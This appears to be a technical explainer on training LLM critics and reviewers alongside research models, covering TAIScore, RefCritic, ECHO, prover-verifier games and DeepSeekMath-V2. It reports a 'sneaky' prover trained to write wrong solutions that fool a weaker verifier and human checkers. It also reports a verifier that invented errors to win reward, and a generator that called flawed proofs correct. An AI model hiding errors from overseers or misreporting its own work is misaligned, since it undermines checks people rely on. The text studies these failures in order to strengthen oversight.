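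| Comparison | What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's verdicts and the true answers | The drafts | False rejections and false acceptances |
| Revision with and without the critique | The rejected drafts and the refiner | What the critique adds to a second try |
| The current refiner and a stronger one | The drafts and critiques | Whether the current refiner fails to carry out good critiques |
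| The current reviewer and a stronger or cheaper one | The drafts and the refiner | Whether to spend more or less on the reviewer |
| Review and several independent drafts | The research model and the budget | Whether review is the best use of the money |

The stronger refiner should also revise the drafts without critiques, because it may improve them on its own. If it does much better than the current refiner only when it has the critiques, the current refiner probably can't make full use of them. The developer can then pay for a better refiner or have the reviewer ask for smaller changes. If neither refiner does better with the critiques than on a second try without them, the reviewer's verdicts may still be useful for deciding which drafts to revise.

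The developer can then use the formula for repairs minus damage to calculate the gain from each pair and weigh it against the pair's cost. A more expensive reviewer is worth its extra cost only if it gains enough over the next cheaper one. Comparing it with no review would credit it with improvements that the cheaper one also makes.

Having the reviewer judge each wrong draft twice shows whether a second opinion from it is worth anything. If it accepts 30% of the wrong drafts on one reading and 15.3% on both, the correlation between its verdicts is:

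(0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3

If the two verdicts were independent, with a correlation of zero, only 9% of the wrong drafts would pass both reviews. A repeat review adds less as the correlation gets closer to one.

A small test can make a reviewer look safer than it is. Llama-3.1-8B rejected none of Tanveer's 52 correct drafts, but a reviewer that wrongly rejects nearly 6% of correct drafts would also reject none of them about one time in twenty. By the same standard, gpt-oss-20b's single false rejection is consistent with a true rate of almost 9%, even before counting its unusable reviews.

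Showing that a reviewer rejects fewer than 1% of correct drafts requires it to accept about 300 of them in a row. The *Hard2Verify* annotators took 90 minutes per solution, and marking 300 drafts at that pace would take 450 hours.

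## Can a reviewer and a research model be trained to fit each other?

If tests show that a research model can't use its reviewer's critiques, or that the reviewer can't judge the research model's drafts, a developer who can change the models' weights can train one to fit the other instead of replacing it. The reviewer can learn to write critiques that the research model can act on, or the research model can learn to write work that the reviewer can check. The reviewer can also keep learning as the research model improves.

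### Scoring a critique by its revision

Kim and colleagues, whose experiments revealed the reachability gap, designed a reward that takes it into account. They call it TAIScore, for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. Each training step has five parts:

1. The research model, Qwen3-8B, writes a draft.
2. The critic, which starts as a copy of the same model, writes four critiques of the draft.
3. The research model revises the draft four times, once after each critique.
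4. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the prompt, draft, critique and revision together. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows it, whether the targeted aspect improves and whether everything stays faithful to the prompt. It then gives one overall score from 1 to 10.
5. Training makes the critiques that scored above the average of the four more likely, and those below it less likely.

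The strength of each change depends on the critique's advantage:

advantage = (score − mean of the four scores) / standard deviation of the four scores

Four critiques that score 8, 6, 6 and 4 get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. They share the same draft and refiner, so their scores differ only because of the critiques themselves and some chance in the revising and judging. An ambitious critique that the refiner carries out badly should score low, and so should an easy request that improves nothing important.

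The research model also learns from the critiques. It revises its drafts for several thousand prompts, and gpt-oss-120B compares each revision with the draft without seeing the critique. When gpt-oss-120B rates the revision higher, training makes the research model more likely to write that version in the first place. Kim and colleagues tried both training the critic fully before the research model and alternating between the two for three rounds, using the same total amount of data.

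The table shows how well the research model then wrote without a critic. WritingBench scores are out of 100. The last column is the share of expected key points that the model's reports covered on a deep research benchmark.

| Critic used to train the research model | WritingBench | Key points covered |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained research model) | 72.33 | 71.93% |
| gpt-oss-120B, without critic training | 75.41 | 73.46% |
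| 8B, rewarded only for the quality of its critiques | 75.18 | 74.19% |
| 8B, rewarded only for better revisions | 75.63 | 74.37% |
| 8B, rewarded with TAIScore | 75.96 | 75.21% |
| 8B, rewarded with TAIScore, both models trained in turn | 76.72 | 76.14% |

The 8B critic trained with TAIScore beat a critic 15 times its size by only 0.55 points on WritingBench, while the larger critic had already added about 3. The reported margin of error, about 0.1 points, reflects three sets of outputs from one trained model and doesn't include variation between training runs. Human readers saw a clearer difference. Three annotators compared writing from the models trained with each critic on 50 prompts, and the majority preferred the model trained with the 8B critic on 35 and the other on 7.

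The 120B model still supplied every score that the 8B critic learned from, so the result shows that a large model can be more useful for grading critiques than for writing them, but not that a small critic can learn without one. The scores don't seem to be specific to the 120B model. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 revisions, the two judges agreed on a best critique for 89.5% of the prompts.

The trained critic's critiques raised the scores of the research model's drafts by 2.78 points even before Kim and colleagues trained that model, compared with 0.97 for revising without a critique. A critique of a different draft added only 0.55, so the benefit came from what the critic said about each draft.

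One experiment tested whether a critic has to match its research model. Three 8B critics were each trained for a different research model, then used to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B itself raised the model's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained for Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained for Llama-3.2-3B. An untrained 120B critic raised the score by 3.08 points, more than either mismatched critic. A developer who replaces the research model may therefore lose the advantage of a specially trained critic.

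This doesn't show why matching helps. The matched critic practised on Qwen3-8B's drafts, so it could have learned that model's typical mistakes as well as which changes the model can make. The extra 0.76 points from training both models in turn are also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues credit the critic's adaptation, but the research model could also learn from fresh drafts of its own in each round, and they did not run three rounds with an unchanged critic for comparison.

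TAIScore needs no answer key, so it is one of the few methods here that could work for research papers. But the critic learns whatever the judge rewards. If the judge lacks knowledge of a field's customs, it could train the critic to make irrelevant demands like the one GPT-5.2 made of the particle-physics paper.

### Training with an answer key

With an answer key, a program can check whether a critique led to a correct revision. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained mathematics critics with this reward:

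reward = *J* + *λ*·*R*

*J* is 1 if the critic's verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The refiner writes eight revisions after each critique, and *R* is the share of them that reach the right answer. *R* counts only if the draft was wrong and the critic rejected it. With *λ* at 1, the critic earns 1 + 3/8 = 1.375 for a justified rejection that leads to three correct revisions, and 1 for a justified rejection that leads to none.

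Tang and colleagues first showed why rewarding the critic for helping the research model revise might be necessary. They trained a Qwen2.5-14B critic to imitate reviews with correct verdicts. Its verdicts on AIME 2025 answers were 80.6% accurate, compared with 51.8% when the untrained model reviewed itself. But the research model scored only 15.0% after revision, compared with 14.5% after self-review. The critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and its advice was vague.

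Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised the score after revision to 18.5%. Another 300 steps with the refiner's success included in the reward raised it to 21.2%, while 300 more steps on verdicts alone raised it to 19.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to judge drafts, and rewarding the refiner's success explains about 1.6 points of the 6.8-point gain over the unreviewed score of 14.4%. With a stronger base model, rewarding the refiner's success added 1.2 points on AIME 2025, but the score on AIME 2024 fell by 0.7.

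An answer key can show that a draft is wrong, but not where the error is. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use full reference solutions to get more detailed feedback. They give one copy of the critic the reference solution, so it can find the error by comparing the draft with it. Another copy learns to write the same feedback without seeing the solution.

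The test used problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time. After up to 20 rounds of review and revision, the model scored 20.6% with an untrained copy of itself as critic and 27.4% with a trained one. With a trained 4B critic, half the size, it scored 26.4%, which preserved most of the gain.

Part of the gain came from better critiques. In one test, Wu and Raghunathan supplied the correct verdicts and varied only the feedback. The untrained critic's feedback added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and training the critic added another 3.2.

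Imitation didn't help in Wu and Raghunathan's experiments either, but it did in *CriticGen*, where a model learned from GPT-5's examples to write a suggestion and then revise the answer itself. The revisions improved 73% of answers on the criterion in question and made about 7% worse. Because the same model wrote and applied the suggestions, it never had to fit its advice to another model's abilities. GPT-5 also graded the revisions, and it may have favoured a model trained on GPT-5's examples.

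### Writing work that a weaker reviewer can check

More accurate models don't necessarily write reasoning that weaker ones can follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening part of a stronger model's correct reasoning and had them finish the problem. Across 12 stronger models, the more accurate ones tended to write slightly less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, gpt-oss-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and easy to follow.

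A prover-verifier game trains a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller, weaker model, the verifier, can check. The verifier estimates whether each solution is correct. The game aims for completeness, which means that the prover solves the problems and the verifier accepts its solutions, and soundness, which means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, however persuasive.

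Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a prover and a verifier together, using models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. The verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then learned to play a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, in which it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The verifier then trained again on solutions from all the rounds so far, including the sneaky ones that had fooled it. Without the sneaky solutions, the prover could have won just by learning to sound convincing.

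As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones less accurately. The same training therefore also produced a model that was better at hiding its errors.

The game also made the prover less accurate. The prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). This loss is called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee avoid it by splitting the prover's job between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

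In Kim and Lee's experiment on school mathematics, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%. The ordinary prover may have scored poorly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The experiment also used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

A translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so it could make a false result more convincing. Only a good verifier prevents this, and both versions of the game need known answers to train the verifier. In research, a translation step might still help a reviewer follow a correct but unusual derivation, but the reviewer would also have to be able to catch errors.

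### Critics that fall behind

A critic that suits a research model today may suit it less well after the model improves, because the model will make different mistakes. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, address this with ECHO, a method that trains an agent and its critic together. The agent attempts a task and gets a score between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again after each one. The agent learns from the attempts that score highest, and the critic from the critiques that lead to the largest improvements:

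critic's reward = ln((1.1 − score before) / (1.1 − score after))

The logarithm gives more credit for improving work that is already good. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Li and colleagues chose this because the last few flaws are the hardest to find.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores on four benchmarks after training with no critic, with a critic whose weights stayed fixed, and with a critic trained alongside the model.

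| | Online shopping | Household tasks | Simulated science | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Fixed critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Critic trained alongside | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

The fixed critic lowered the science score by more than 10 points compared with no critic. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent relied too heavily on advice that missed the point. But the fixed critic seems to have had no training as a critic, so it may have been poor from the start. A fairer test would train a critic first and then freeze it.

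There is better evidence that the right kind of advice changes during training. On the shopping tasks, the share of critiques giving only general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late, while the share identifying a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. The fixed critic also did well on these tasks at first, before its agent's progress slowed. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) similarly reports that a fixed verifier made more errors as the generator improved, and that joint training reduced those errors.

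Training both models took 11% to 25% longer than training the agent without a critic, a modest increase for these gains. The larger obstacle for research is that papers have no official score. ECHO's critic receives one for every attempt and learns from the score of the next attempt.

### Labels for proofs that are hard to check

A reviewer that keeps learning needs drafts with reliable labels, which become harder to get as the research model improves. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with mathematical proofs, whose errors became too subtle for people to label quickly. They solved it by using more computation to check the proofs.

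Shao and colleagues trained a verifier that lists a proof's errors and gives it a score of 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). It first learned from proofs that experts had scored, with a reward for matching their scores. The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the error, so they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. Adding the meta-verifier's grade to the reward raised the average quality of the reviews from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, without making the scores less accurate.

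Together, the verifier and meta-verifier can label a new proof automatically. The verifier reviews the proof many times. When a review reports an error, the meta-verifier checks that review several times, and a majority vote decides whether it holds up. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no review finds a genuine error, the proof gets a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to an expert.

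More reviews help here because one confirmed error is enough to reject a proof. If each review independently has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, 30 reviews have a 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96% chance of finding it at least once. But under Han's rule that a draft must pass every check, repeated reviews also rejected more and more correct drafts. The meta-verifier limits this because a mistaken objection must also pass its checks.

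Automatic labelling can't catch a flaw that every review misses. The flawed proof gets a score of 1, and training on that score teaches the next verifier that such proofs are correct, so a blind spot could become permanent. Shao and colleagues used no human labels in the last two rounds of training, and they report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

They also kept the proof generator and the verifier close in ability by building each from the other. The generator starts from the verifier's weights, and the next verifier starts from a model trained in both writing and verifying proofs. But when the generator had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

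Shao and colleagues dealt with this by rewarding the generator for honest self-assessment. The proof's quality counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A generator that writes a worthless proof and describes its flaws accurately receives 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect receives nothing.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. It used a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 reviews of each proof. The approach suits proofs because everything needed to find an error is on the page. A research paper can contain errors, such as wrong reference labels, that a reviewer can't find by rereading the paper.

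### Learning to need less review

The research model can also learn to write as if it had already read the critique. Jin and colleagues, whose weak critics helped a strong model follow instructions, trained strong models this way. The strong model answers a question, the weak model critiques the answer, and the strong model revises it. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. One copy of the strong model then reads the critique. At each word of the original answer, a second copy that hasn't seen the critique learns to match the first copy's prediction of the next word. The weak critic never changes, but it writes new critiques as the strong model's answers change.

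The gains on instruction following were fairly steady, but those on science questions did not last. Qwen3-4B's average score on 121 questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the training data, then fell to 39.3% after ten. Choosing the number of passes after seeing the scores makes the method look better than it is.

The filter relies on known answers, so this is not a pure test of weak supervision. A critique can pass if the strong model already had the right answer and ignored the critique. A model can also learn from known answers without a critic, so any improvement can't be attributed entirely to the weak critic.

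Wu and Raghunathan provide a better comparison. They took a research model that had stopped improving under ordinary training and trained it inside the review loop, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. This raised the accuracy of its first drafts on the hard problems from 36.7% to 47.7% in tests without a reviewer, while more ordinary training brought no gain.

Much of that improvement didn't depend on the trained critic. Across the hard problems and an even harder set, first-draft scores rose from 23.7% to 31.2% after training with the trained critic, and to 29.8% after training in which the research model reviewed itself. The difference was larger when reviews continued during the test. After 20 rounds, the model scored 43.3% with the trained critic and 39.4% with its own reviews.
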